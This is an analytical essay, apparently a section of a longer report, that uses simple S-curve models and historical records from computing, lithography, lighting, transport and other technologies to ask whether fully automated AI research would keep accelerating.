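Camuffo and colleagues calculate the value of a firm's knowledge under different assumptions, giving less weight to later knowledge. With a 2% chance of finding a new theory, doubling the search speed raises this value by about half. Increasing the chance from 2% to 5% slightly lowers the value when search is slow, because the firm moves on before it has made full use of its old theory. When search is fast, the same increase raises the value by about 5%. The ability to find new theories therefore becomes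 more useful as AI gets faster at exploiting old ones, but the model does not include how a firm would acquire that ability. In their simulation comparing slow and fast firms, the fast firm has shorter, steeper cycles and produces more ideas. It also has more resources and a better chance of finding new theories, so speed alone does not account for the difference.

Camuffo and colleagues also find that American public companies between 1980 and 2021 tended to patent across a wider range of technologies when their search sped up. This is weak evidence that speed leads to exploration, because the measure of speed compares a firm's patents in one year with its patents in familiar fields the next year. A firm that moves into new fields will tend to have fewer patents in the old ones, so exploration could raise measured speed rather than result from it.

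### A chain of S-curves

The models differ in how new methods arrive, but a simple example with invented numbers shows which features decide the outcome. In the example, AI does all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips, and progress comes from a series of sub-paradigms. Each one makes AI software ten times as efficient before it runs out, which lets the company run ten times as many AI researchers. For simplicity, the workforce grows only at the end of each sub-paradigm. The first sub-paradigm takes 12 months, and the length of each later one depends on how much more research effort it needs than the one before.

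| Effort compared with the last sub-paradigm | First | Second | Third | Fourth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.43 |
| 10 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 20 times | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 0.77 |

This works like Eth and Davidson's paper-counting example, except that each step is a sub-paradigm instead of a doubling. In the first row, the second sub-paradigm needs five times as much effort as the first but has ten times as many researchers, so it takes half as long.

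The values of r follow from counting doublings. Each sub-paradigm multiplies performance by 10. Once the series has been running for a while, each also multiplies cumulative effort by the cost factor in the first column. That gives:

r = log 10 / log (cost factor)

For a cost factor of 5, this is 1 / 0.70, or 1.43. If each sub-paradigm multiplied efficiency by a number other than 10, that number would replace the 10, and progress would accelerate whenever the gain exceeded the cost factor.

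Every method in the table runs out, so one method's S-curve can flatten while overall progress keeps accelerating, grows steadily or slows down. But the first row assumes that the next method is always ready, that ten times as many researchers work ten times as fast, and that every method brings the same gain. The next table starts from the fivefold case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the fivefold case | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
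|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Each step has a fixed delay of 3 months | 15 months | 9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Labour rises tenfold once, with no further feedback | 1.2 months | 6 | 30 | 150 |
| Ten times the labour works only four times as fast | 12 months | 15 | 19 | 23 |
| The gain halves each time (10, 5, 2.5, 1.25) | 12 months | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A new sub-paradigm becomes available only every 24 months | 24 months | 24 | 24 | 24 |

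A fixed delay of three months in each step acts as a minimum generation time, as in Ord's account. The research soon takes almost no time, so progress settles at a tenfold gain every three months. The growth rate levels off at five times its value in the first step.

In the case of a single rise in labour, the company gets ten times as many researchers at the start and never gets any more. The first step takes just over a month, and each later step takes five times as long as the one before. The growth rate therefore falls after a one-off speed-up, although the first step could easily look like the start of an explosion.

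**Duplicated work.** With λ at 0.6, a tenfold increase in the workforce makes research only about four times as fast. Cost rises fivefold, so progress slows down. A small improvement in how well AI researchers work together would be enough to reverse this result.

**Shrinking gains.** If each sub-paradigm brings half the gain of the one before, the second takes half as long as the first. The third takes as long as the second but brings a smaller gain, so growth is already slowing. The fourth takes a year and improves efficiency by only a quarter.

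AI researchers might have to wait for the next method if it depends on an accidental discovery, as in Olsson's account, or on a new kind of chip that needs a new factory. Suppose they finish the work on the first four sub-paradigms in 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then have to wait 12, 18, 21 and 22.5 months for the next one. Someone who watched only the busy periods would see each burst of progress take half as long as the last, but over the longer run efficiency would still rise tenfold every two years.

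The fixed delay and the wait for a successor work in the same way, but their different lengths lead to very different futures. A three-month delay leaves room for a large speed-up, while a two-year wait leaves little or none if people had already been keeping up with new methods as they arrived. Whether automation causes sustained acceleration therefore depends on how the gain, the cost and the waiting time change from one curve to the next. Evidence about how quickly AI can improve an existing method covers only part of this.

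### Measuring r on one curve

A chain of S-curves also makes r hard to measure. Suppose people have put 100 researcher-years into a field, and that the next sub-paradigm will take another 400 and make the technology ten times as efficient. Cumulative effort rises fivefold, so r over the whole sub-paradigm is 1.43.

The gains do not come evenly. Suppose the first 100 of those researcher-years raise efficiency fivefold, and the remaining 300 only double it. An analyst who measures only the first stretch finds that one doubling of cumulative effort produced 2.3 doublings of efficiency, and so overestimates r at 2.3. An analyst who measures only the second stretch underestimates r at 0.76 and concludes that automated research would slow down.

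If the sub-paradigm instead needs 1,900 researcher-years rather than 400, with the same fivefold gain from the first 100, the early measurement is still 2.3, but r over the whole sub-paradigm is only 0.77. A chain that accelerates and a chain that slows down can therefore have the same early measurement. They differ in how many researcher-years it takes to get through the later, harder part of the curve and to reach the next curve.

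During the slow early part of its S-curve, a new method usually performs worse than the old one, so work on it adds to total effort without improving the best available performance. Counting that work makes estimates from late in the old method's curve less accurate, because the old method's returns look even lower than they are. If analysts leave the work out, they underestimate the effort the new method took.

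Growiec and Schumacher similarly warn that economists who use a single equation for technology to compare historical research spending and productivity could make a systematic error if opportunity has been changing. The range for r in Davidson and Houlden's simulation may have this problem, because it comes mainly from image-recognition software. A better estimate would cover several complete curves and include the effort people spent finding each successor.

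Even a good estimate of r could leave out the waiting time. In the example with a new sub-paradigm every 24 months, r is 1.43 if analysts count only the effort that the work needed. If they also count the effort of AI researchers who had nothing useful to do, cumulative effort rises tenfold with each step and r falls to 1, which matches the steady growth in the example.

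## The record in computing

The best-known argument that a chain of S-curves can accelerate rests on computing, where such a chain has been measured over a long period. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) divides the history of computing into five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches that an electric current opens and closes), vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which hold many transistors on one chip. Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that a new one has taken over each time, so computing as a whole kept improving.

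Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of 49 machines from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would buy. On the chart's logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth would make a straight line, but the points curve upwards. By his figures, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The overall trend continued through four changes of paradigm and got steeper. If information technologies usually behave like this, diminishing gains from one AI method are weak evidence that AI progress as a whole will slow down.

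### The choice of machines

Kurzweil calls his 49 machines "famous" and gives no rule for choosing them. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post with an updated version of the chart, describes each dot as the best price-performance of its day. The chart includes a tabulator from the 1890 US census and the computer that predicted Eisenhower's election, and a machine can be famous for such things without having the best price-performance. Anyone choosing machines in hindsight can also leave out those that don't fit the curve.

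Muehlhauser and Rieber report in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that they could not find the data sources for a later version of the chart. They compiled their own series and found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. So the choice of machines probably did not create the growth, though it could have exaggerated the acceleration.

Kurzweil's main critic, Ilkka Tuomi, argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that people have stretched Moore's law far beyond Gordon Moore's original assumptions. According to a summary by Arnold Kling, Tuomi found that the data fit a doubling time closer to three years than to the popular figure of 18 months. Over thirty years, a three-year doubling time produces about a thousandfold gain instead of a millionfold one.

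Kurzweil replied that, if Tuomi were right, two computers he had used could never have existed: a machine at MIT in 1967 that cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second, and a recent $2,000 machine that ran a billion. But comparing two machines shows only the total improvement, and the dispute was about the pattern of improvement in between. Muehlhauser and Rieber think the two men were partly arguing about different things, because Tuomi used "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil used it loosely.

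### A statistical test

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the shape of the path with data that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. The data cover three functions:

- storing information, from punched cards to optical discs
- transmitting it, from single cables to optical ones
- computing with it, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits

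Each function has one series for performance and one for performance relative to cost, making six in all. Five of them go back to the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues followed Koh and Magee in keeping only machines that beat all earlier ones, so each series tracks the best result to date.

Koh and Magee had assumed that all six grew exponentially. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a more flexible curve:

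performance = (1 + s(a + bt))^(1/s)

Here t is the date, a and b set the level and slope, and s sets the shape. As s approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. Growth is slower than exponential if s is positive and faster if it is negative. Nagy and colleagues also allowed errors in neighbouring years to be correlated, since the machines in an unusually good run are not independent observations. The estimated s was statistically significantly below zero in all six series, so they rejected the plain exponential for each.

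When s is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year. If it were three years in 1900, two in 1950 and one in 2000, it would reach zero in 2050, and performance would become infinite. That can't happen, so growth would have to depart from the curve before then. Nagy and colleagues could estimate the date of this singularity for each series, but the errors were too large for the dates to mean much.

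They also tried Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and a curve made of two ordinary exponentials, in which the growth rate changes once. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the two-piece curve did better than the flexible curve in five of the six series, while Kurzweil's did worse than the flexible curve in four. The differences were too small to show which curve fit best.

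Nagy and colleagues ruled out a constant growth rate, but more than a century of data was not enough to determine whether the rate had risen once, as in the two-piece curve, or kept rising, as in the other two. This makes it hard to settle from history whether automated research would bring a one-off speed-up or sustained acceleration.

They were cautious about forecasts for the same reason. The curves lie close together over the years with data but "diverge wildly" after that. A two-piece curve is also a poor basis for prediction, because a trend that has changed once could change again. Growth might also stop well before any physical limit, since the cost of a chip factory had been doubling every three years.

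### When the fast growth began

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist Nordhaus found a sharp break in that growth. He compared the performance of 253 devices with that of a person calculating by hand. Performance improved perhaps tenfold from skilled clerks to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. Even in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion won four of five contests in Tokyo against the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan.

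Nordhaus's best estimate for the start of the fast growth is 1944, though the data fit neighbouring years almost as well. Before 1945, the regression finds no clear fall in the cost of computing. Converted into halving times, the later rates are:

| Period | Time for the cost of computing to halve |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
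| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

If computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, as Kurzweil says, it grew about ten thousandfold. Nordhaus's account implies that most of any such gain came in the last few years of that period. Averaging over all forty years makes a sudden jump look like the slow early part of a steepening curve.

After 1945, progress slowed for several decades and then sped up sharply around 1985, so this period doesn't show steady acceleration either. The slowest decade came soon after the 1971 arrival of a major new technology, the microprocessor, which puts a computer's whole central processor on one chip. A new S-curve with a slow start might explain this, but Nordhaus left the cause open. The gains after 1985 came without any change of paradigm. Nordhaus points out that they relied on "a largely unchanged core architecture",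 with chips descended from Intel's first microprocessor.

Nordhaus warns that the early data are crude. Only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940 have price and performance figures that he considers reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. An error of that size could move the start of the fast growth by a few years, but a ten-thousandfold improvement before the war would still show in the data.

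### Inside the integrated circuit

The last of Kurzweil's five paradigms contains several S-curves. For decades, chip makers could shrink transistors and fit twice as many into the same area without using more power, a pattern called Dennard scaling. After it ended around 2004, heat prevented designers from raising the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, as fast as before. Muehlhauser and Rieber note that clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004, while the number of transistors per chip kept rising.

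Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This helps with work that a program can split up, but does little for a task whose steps must follow one another. Many AI calculations can be split up well, and from about 2010 developers increasingly ran them on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video and games. Google also built chips specifically for machine learning.

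Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using standard tests of processors and their prices. Their annual rates give these halving times:

| Cost of computing | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors, many integer tasks at once | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Ordinary processors, one integer task at a time | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
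| GPUs | no data | 2.1 years (from 2006) | 3.7 years |

The 12.5-year figure is so uncertain that there may have been no improvement at all. Progress in ordinary processors had clearly flattened, and GPUs improved faster but also slowed. Coyle and Hampton's estimate for chips as a whole after 2015 depends heavily on how quickly they assume users switched to GPUs. Costs took about 16 years to halve if users switched slowly, and less than four if they switched quickly.

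These figures offer a rough test of a formula in Kurzweil's essay that was fitted to the twentieth-century data. The formula implies that computing per dollar should have doubled about once a year between 2015 and 2022, nearly four times as fast as it did for GPUs. The comparison is a little unfair to Kurzweil because Coyle and Hampton measured GPUs at one fixed level of numerical precision, and AI developers have also gained by switching to less precise arithmetic.

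Grace (2017) also found that price-performance was improving more slowly than usual, but warned that the historical records disagreed with one another. In February 2025, Rik Blok, who tracked the prices of computer components for many years, added a note to *Trends in Computing* saying that the trends had already shown a "dramatic slowdown" by 2021, when the data end. Blok added that the trends of 2025 looked remarkably different from the old ones. Neither Blok's series nor Coyle and Hampton's covers the AI chips of 2025 and 2026, so a later recovery is possible.

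The LessWrong post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defends Kurzweil's trend. It adds a single GPU from 2023 to the chart and describes the trend as essentially unbroken. On this view, slower growth in GPUs is the flattening of one S-curve, and a new paradigm may restore the pace. The post estimates an improvement by 2030 of about tenfold if growth stays exponential and closer to a thousandfold if it keeps accelerating. However, a pause between paradigms cannot be distinguished from the end of acceleration until a new paradigm arrives.

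### Limits that moved

Predictions that a curve is about to flatten also have a poor record. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, fitted an S-curve to Moore's original data on the number of components per chip. The curve levelled off below 10,000, but by 2008 the actual number was about a billion.

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, explains in detail how engineers got one such limit wrong. In optical lithography, a machine shines light through a patterned mask to print circuits on a silicon wafer. The smallest feature it can print follows from a formula in optics:

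smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens. The constant k depends partly on the optics and the light-sensitive coating of the wafer. In the late 1970s, industry experts thought they knew the limit of each quantity, and they predicted that optical lithography would stop improving at about 1.4 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and that X-rays or electron beams would replace it within the 1980s.

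| | Wavelength (microns) | Aperture | k | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 0.436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Limit predicted at the time | 0.240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| With larger lenses | 0.240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| With k as low as in research settings | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The experts had the right formula but misjudged the limits on its variables. They had assumed that lens-making was a mature science, but Nikon and Canon then made a series of breakthroughs in lens design. A larger lens keeps the image sharp over a smaller depth, and chip makers had insisted on a depth three times the size of the smallest feature, which made an aperture above 0.17 useless. They learned to manage with a depth about equal to the feature size, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Better coatings and tighter control of production lowered k.

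IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography while optical machines kept their lead. By the time Henderson wrote, experts had revised their estimate of the optical limit to about 0.2 microns and expected chipmakers to reach it within three or four years.

Much of this progress came from lens makers, chemists and customers rather than from changes to the machine's basic design. An AI method could similarly outlast its predicted limit because of better data or chips. But automated researchers working only on software would control just some of those improvements, and might have to wait for the rest.

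### Effort and selection

Except for Henderson's, these records plot progress only against time. Henderson also plotted the smallest feature size against cumulative research effort in person-years, and found that gains came rapidly at first but later took more effort. So optical lithography was getting harder to improve even while it was passing its predicted limits. The longer series do not include research effort, even though chip makers' research spending rose from about $125 million in 1965 to $28 billion in 2004, by Magee's figures.

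Kurzweil's explanation of the acceleration also depends on rising spending. Like Solomonoff, he models computers that help to design better computers. He assumes that computing per dollar is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the total computing in use. With constant spending on computers, this gives exponential growth, the same as an r of 1. Kurzweil gets a rising growth rate only by adding exponentially growing spending. If AI improved its own software on a fixed stock of chips, the same equations would predict a constant growth rate.

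Since 2005, the cost of computing has fallen more slowly than before, even though chip designers have had ever more powerful computers to work with. This is another reason to doubt that fully automated research would keep accelerating, but a weak one, because people were still doing much of the research.

Kurzweil could also build a striking chart from computing because computing improved so quickly. Nordhaus found that its productivity had grown far faster than that of any other good or service in the historical record. The price of electricity relative to wages fell about 6% a year in its first half-century, while that of computing fell 47% a year after the Second World War. Magee counted more than 40 long series with roughly exponential progress, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year. Computing proves that overall progress can accelerate while progress in each method levels off, but we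 can't tell how often that happens from a technology chosen for its success.

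## The record in lighting, transport and other technologies

Artificial light has a longer record than computing and has also passed through a chain of different methods. In the mid-1990s Nordhaus set out to measure what light had cost since prehistory. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kg of wood, then lit a Roman oil lamp, and recorded the brightness of each with a light meter. He then worked out how much light people could get in return for sixty hours of work. Expressed as hours of light from a modern bulb, the results were:

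| Source of light | Light from sixty hours of work |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten-filament bulb, 1920 | more than 5 months |
| Light bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, early 1990s | 52 years |

Some of this gain came from rising wages, not better lamps. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) avoids this problem by giving prices in inflation-adjusted pounds. It tracks the British price of a million lumen-hours, roughly the light from a 60-watt filament bulb left on for two months. (A lumen is a unit of visible light, and a candle gives about 13.) The halving times below are calculated from these prices.

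| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours (pounds of 2000) | Halving time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1711 | 15,000 | |
| 1750 | 14,500 | about 800 years |
| 1800 | 8,000 | 58 years |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 31 years |
| 1900 | 250 | 15 years |
| 1950 | 18 | 13 years |
| 2000 | 2.50 | 18 years |

Overall progress in lighting, as in computing, sped up while one method replaced another. The price of light fell faster and faster for two centuries as candles gave way to gas and kerosene and then to electricity, but the fall slowed after 1950. Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, which uses a newer version of the series, puts the price in 2023 at £2.15, barely below the figure for 2000. This understates recent progress, because electricity became much more expensive in Britain while lamps were improving.

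Over the long run, more efficient lamps have lowered the price of light much more than cheaper fuel has. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* attributes a tenfold fall in the price of light between 1300 and 2000 to cheaper fuel and electricity, and a nearly 1,400-fold fall to greater efficiency.

### From candles to LEDs

Efficiency in lumens per watt is a better measure of what research achieved. Our World in Data gives figures for candles and gas, and Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives Nordhaus's figures for filament bulbs. The figures for fluorescent tubes and early LEDs are rougher and come from *By the numbers*, a short history reposted on a torch enthusiasts' forum. The latest LED figure is for some of the better household lamps on a Hong Kong government register, EMSD's *LED Lamps*.

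| Method | Early lumens per watt | Later lumens per watt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candles | 0.03 (1700) | 0.08 (1900) | 3 times |
| Gas lamps | 0.07 (1800) | 0.9 (1950) | 13 times |
| Filament bulbs | 2.6 (1883) | 14 (1990) | 5 times |
| Fluorescent tubes | 50 (1938) | 100 (1990s) | 2 times |
| White LEDs | 5 (1996) | 170 (2026) | 34 times |

Our World in Data concludes that people gained more by switching to a better light source than by improving the one they had. But the two kinds of gain are hard to separate. The first gas lamps were only about twice as efficient as tallow candles, and the first white LEDs were far worse than fluorescent tubes. Both owed most of their eventual lead to later refinement. AI that was good at refining methods but poor at inventing them could therefore still contribute a great deal after each invention.

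New lighting technologies mostly arrived by the time the old ones stopped improving. Fouquet and Pearson say that the filament bulb changed little after the 1930s, and the fluorescent tube came out in 1938. White LEDs took longer because they required a good blue LED. The first LEDs went on sale in the 1960s, but white ones appeared only in 1996. Fluorescent lamps kept raising the best available efficiency during those thirty years.

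An old method can also start improving again. When Edison's and Swan's electric bulbs appeared around 1880, the gas industry responded with the incandescent mantle, a mesh that glows brightly in a flame. Gas lighting improved so much that electric light did not become cheaper than gas until the 1920s. Gas lighting had evidently not been close to its limit when the electric bulb appeared.

*Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) argues that the shape of an S-curve often depends as much on developers' choices as on physics. For example, two electric-car companies relied on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place took the batteries as they were and built stations where drivers could swap an empty one for a full one. Tesla kept developing the batteries, starting with an expensive sports car whose buyers cared less about price. Better Place sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into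 liquidation in 2013, while the cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018. Judging the technology by Better Place's results would have wrongly suggested that it was levelling off. Similarly, an AI method that stops improving after most researchers have moved on to something else may not have reached its limit.

### The limit on white light

Lamps are now approaching a limit that no change of method can remove. Murphy (2013), in *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, splits a lamp's efficiency into two factors:

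lumens per watt of electricity = share of electricity turned into radiation × lumens per watt of radiation

The first factor can't exceed 1. The second depends on the human eye, which is most sensitive to a shade of green. A lamp that emitted only that shade could reach 683 lumens per watt, but everything would look green. White light has to include colours to which the eye is less sensitive, and Murphy calculates that this lowers the maximum to between 250 and 370 lumens per watt. The figure depends on how white the light must be and how accurately it must show colours.

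The same calculation explains why filament bulbs stopped at about 15 lumens per watt. At a filament's temperature, only 6% of the radiation is visible. A hotter filament would be more efficient, but even an ideal one could not exceed 96 lumens per watt, and to reach that it would have to be hotter than the surface of the sun. Tungsten melts at a much lower temperature. Fluorescent tubes and LEDs are not subject to this limit, but the limit on white light applies to every kind of lamp.

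Most white LEDs are blue LEDs with a phosphor coating that turns some of the blue light into other colours. The US Department of Energy's *2019 Lighting R&D* (2020) puts their practical limit at 255 lumens per watt. A lamp that mixed light from LEDs of several colours might reach 325, according to *A Look at the Color Mixed White LED Future* (2022) from the trade news site LightNow, but green and amber LEDs are still too inefficient. In 2025 a Chinese manufacturer said it had a streetlight that reached 250, but LightNow (2025) noted that the claim needed independent testing.

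Nordhaus put an open fire at 0.00235 lumens per watt, and a good household LED now gives about 175, an improvement of 16 doublings. Even Murphy's highest figure for the limit leaves room for only one more. Automating all research on lamps could bring that last doubling sooner, but it could not produce sustained acceleration.

AI software may have much further to go. The 16 doublings amount to just under five orders of magnitude, while the range for AI software in Davidson and Houlden's simulation is six to sixteen. But their range is a guess. Murphy could calculate the limit for light from physics and the sensitivity of the eye, but nobody has a comparable calculation for intelligence.

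People knew the limit but not when they would reach it. *R&D Challenges*, an archived American web page from about 2011, forecast that LEDs would reach roughly 250 lumens per watt by about 2020. A few years later, the US Department of Energy was aiming for complete light fittings to reach 200 by 2020, and noted that LEDs were already getting harder to improve. Its *2022 Solid-State Lighting* (2022) tracked products more efficient than 90% of those on sale. Over a decade, office fittings in this group had risen from 72 to 131 lumens per watt, and household bulbs only from 69 to 92.

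Bulbs lagged behind partly because of price. A manufacturer can save money by using fewer LEDs and running each at a higher current, which wastes more energy. The department now also looks for energy savings outside the lamp, such as directing light only where people need it and dimming it when they don't. Progress in lighting can therefore continue for a while after lumens per watt stop rising.

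### The speed of travel

Transport speed levelled off for different reasons. The forecaster Robert Ayres used it in the 1960s as an example of an envelope. In round numbers, the speeds available to paying passengers were:

| Vehicle | Miles per hour |
|---|---|
| Mail coach, 1820s | 10 |
| Early steam train, 1830s | 30 |
| Fastest steam expresses, 1930s | 100 |
| DC-3 propeller airliner, 1936 | 200 |
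| Last large propeller airliners, 1950s | 350 |
| Boeing 707 jet airliner, 1958 | 570 |
| Boeing 787 jet airliner, 2011 | 560 |

Cars set speed records on special tracks, but on ordinary roads they were seldom faster than express trains. Passenger speed doubled almost six times in about 130 years, but it has not doubled in the nearly seventy years since the first 707s, except for the few people who flew on Concorde.

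Concorde carried passengers at about 1,350 miles per hour from 1976 to 2003, so another doubling of airliner speed was physically possible but expensive. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet. It also made a sonic boom, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which restricted Concorde mainly to ocean routes. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. British Airways and Air France retired them after a fatal crash in 2000, a slump in air travel after the attacks of September 2001 and rising maintenance costs.

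Cost seems to have mattered most. Too few passengers would pay for speed to support a second generation of supersonic airliners, and the ban on supersonic flights over land shrank the market further. Manufacturers instead put their research into making flight cheaper, quieter and safer, which a chart of speed doesn't show.

AI developers could likewise find that customers prefer a cheaper model to a more capable one. But a company that automates its own research would still have a reason to build the more capable model, because it could use that model in its research. Boeing had no such reason to keep increasing speed after customers lost interest, since it did not need a faster airliner to design the next one.

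### Performance and adoption

Many well-known S-curves describe how widely people use a technology rather than how well it works. The systems analyst Arnulf Grübler plotted the growth of canals, railways and surfaced roads, each as a share of the length it finally reached, and found one S-curve after another. The curve for canals flattened because people stopped building them, which has little to do with how much research a better canal would have taken.

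Adoption often lags performance by decades. Hannah notes in *The Global Supply of Lighting in 1900* that the kerosene lamp was still the most important modern source of light in 1900, about twenty years after the first practical electric bulbs. Fouquet (2016), in *Historical energy transitions*, found that even the fastest switch to a new energy source within a single sector took thirty years. The US Department of Energy estimated that LEDs made up 35% of American lighting in 2020 and would reach 84% by 2035. LED use is therefore spreading quickly while LED efficiency is nearing its limit.

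Only performance curves are direct evidence about r, the returns to research. Rapid growth in the number of people using AI could help pay for research, but it is not evidence that research is getting easier. Slow adoption by other industries would not necessarily hold back the feedback loop, because an AI company can start using a better AI researcher as soon as it has one.

### Steps and waits

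Beyond these famous cases, the business researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve on a wider range of technologies. In *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004), they examined performance data for 23 technologies. In a 2005 article on 14 technologies in four markets, they reported that performance stayed flat for long periods and then rose in sharp steps, rather than following a single S-curve.

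In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built a forecasting model on this finding. They collected data on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale in a given year, for a total of 804 technology-years. They counted any improvement, however small, as a step.

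Their model predicts how long a technology will wait for its next step and how large the step will be. It combines the technology's own history with the experience of the others. If a technology has taken only one or two steps, the forecast stays close to the general average, and it relies more on the technology's own record as further steps accumulate. These are some of the averages they estimated:

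| Technology | Introduced | Average wait | Performance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filament bulbs | 1879 | 19.7 years | 1.12 |
| Gas-discharge lamps | 1932 | 14.0 years | 1.31 |
| Magnetic storage | 1937 | 1.3 years | 1.42 |
| LED lighting | 1965 | 3.6 years | 1.40 |
| Liquid-crystal displays | 1967 | 3.3 years | 1.65 |
| Flow batteries | 1980 | 7.6 years | 1.35 |
| Optical storage | 1982 | 10.8 years | 3.6 |

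Across all 25 technologies, the median wait for a better product of the same kind, such as a brighter LED, was about four and a half years. The figure does not cover waits for a new kind of technology. These waits may overstate the gaps between research advances. Sood and colleagues note that production problems, agreements between competitors and regulation can keep the performance of products on sale unchanged for years. A company might make steady progress in its laboratory and release the results all at once.

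To compare their model with its rivals, they held back the last five years of data and predicted them from the earlier years. The table gives the typical error as a percentage, converted from their logarithmic scale. In the second column, the models could also use information such as a technology's age and the number of its competitors.

| Model | Performance history only | With extra information |
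|---|---|---|
| Step and wait | 22% | 14% |
| No change for five years | 27% | not applicable |
| S-curve (logistic) | 31% | 36% |
| Steady exponential growth | 57% | 35% |

The step-and-wait model did best, but a forecast of no change did almost as well when the models had only performance histories. The median wait was about four and a half years, so many technologies barely moved during a five-year test. The test is therefore good evidence against smooth exponential growth over short periods, but weaker evidence against an S-curve over several decades, because many small steps can still form an S shape overall.

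All the models did badly on LEDs. The best was wrong by a factor of about three on average, and the step-and-wait model by a factor of four. LED lighting was improving quickly at the time and was about to replace almost everything else. A median error hides this kind of failure, but for someone trying to foresee the next paradigm in AI, the failure matters more than the accurate forecasts for filament bulbs.

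### Did the waits get shorter?

Sood and colleagues found that newer technologies improved in larger steps, with shorter waits between them, and concluded that technological improvement was accelerating. They suggested that higher research spending, more researchers and better tools might explain this. If so, AI that supplied far more researchers might shorten the waits further.

Their own averages show a less consistent pattern. In lighting, the average wait between steps was 3.6 years for LEDs and almost 20 for filament bulbs. Newer technologies also had shorter waits in data transfer. But in computer memory, the oldest technology, magnetic storage, had the shortest wait. Monitors show no clear trend, and the newest type of car battery had the longest wait. Many of the newer technologies are also digital, so part of the overall trend could reflect the difference between electronics and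 lamps rather than the age of the technology.

Newer technologies would also tend to look faster even if nothing had changed, because their records are shorter. The data end in 2009, so a technology introduced in 2002 could not have shown a wait longer than seven years, whereas filament bulbs had 130 years.

The number of competing technologies had a clearer effect. When more of them shared a market, each improved less often and in smaller steps. Sood and colleagues think this is because the competitors divide a limited supply of money and researchers. If so, extra researchers should shorten the time between steps, and AI could help by letting a company pursue every promising method at once. In the case of the gas mantle, however, competition from electric light made gas lighting improve faster. The study has no data on research spending, so it cannot show whether divided resources explain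 the slower improvement.

The longer history of lighting gives only a rough indication of what research contributed. In an interview carried by the American radio station WFDD, Nordhaus says that lighting improved very modestly from Babylonian times until around 1800, and far faster after that. The programme's presenters link the change to the growing number of scientists in the nineteenth century. But Britain also had cheap coal, growing cities and a new network of gas pipes, so research was not the only cause.

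### What a wider sample suggests for AI

Each time progress in a major lighting method slowed after 1800, a successor was available or in development. In transport, engineers had a successor to the ordinary jet, but airlines could not operate it profitably. This evidence suggests that a slowdown in one AI method, such as scaling up pretraining, would be a weak reason to expect AI progress as a whole to stop. It would be a stronger reason if nobody could name a plausible successor, or if the successor cost far more to run.

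These histories probably overstate how reliably a better technology follows an existing one. People write histories of lighting because it improved so much. Fouquet and Pearson report that the price of light in Britain fell thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, while passenger transport became only three times cheaper and the cost of heating fell by 40%. All three could draw on the same country's scientists and engineers. Someone who knew only about lighting would have greatly overestimated progress in the other two.

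Sood and colleagues' sample is broader, but it includes only technologies that reached the market. Of its 25 technologies, only wireless data transfer improved as fast as the popular 18-month version of Moore's law. Choosing a successor technology in advance can also be expensive. General Motors spent over a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells before lithium-ion batteries overtook them.

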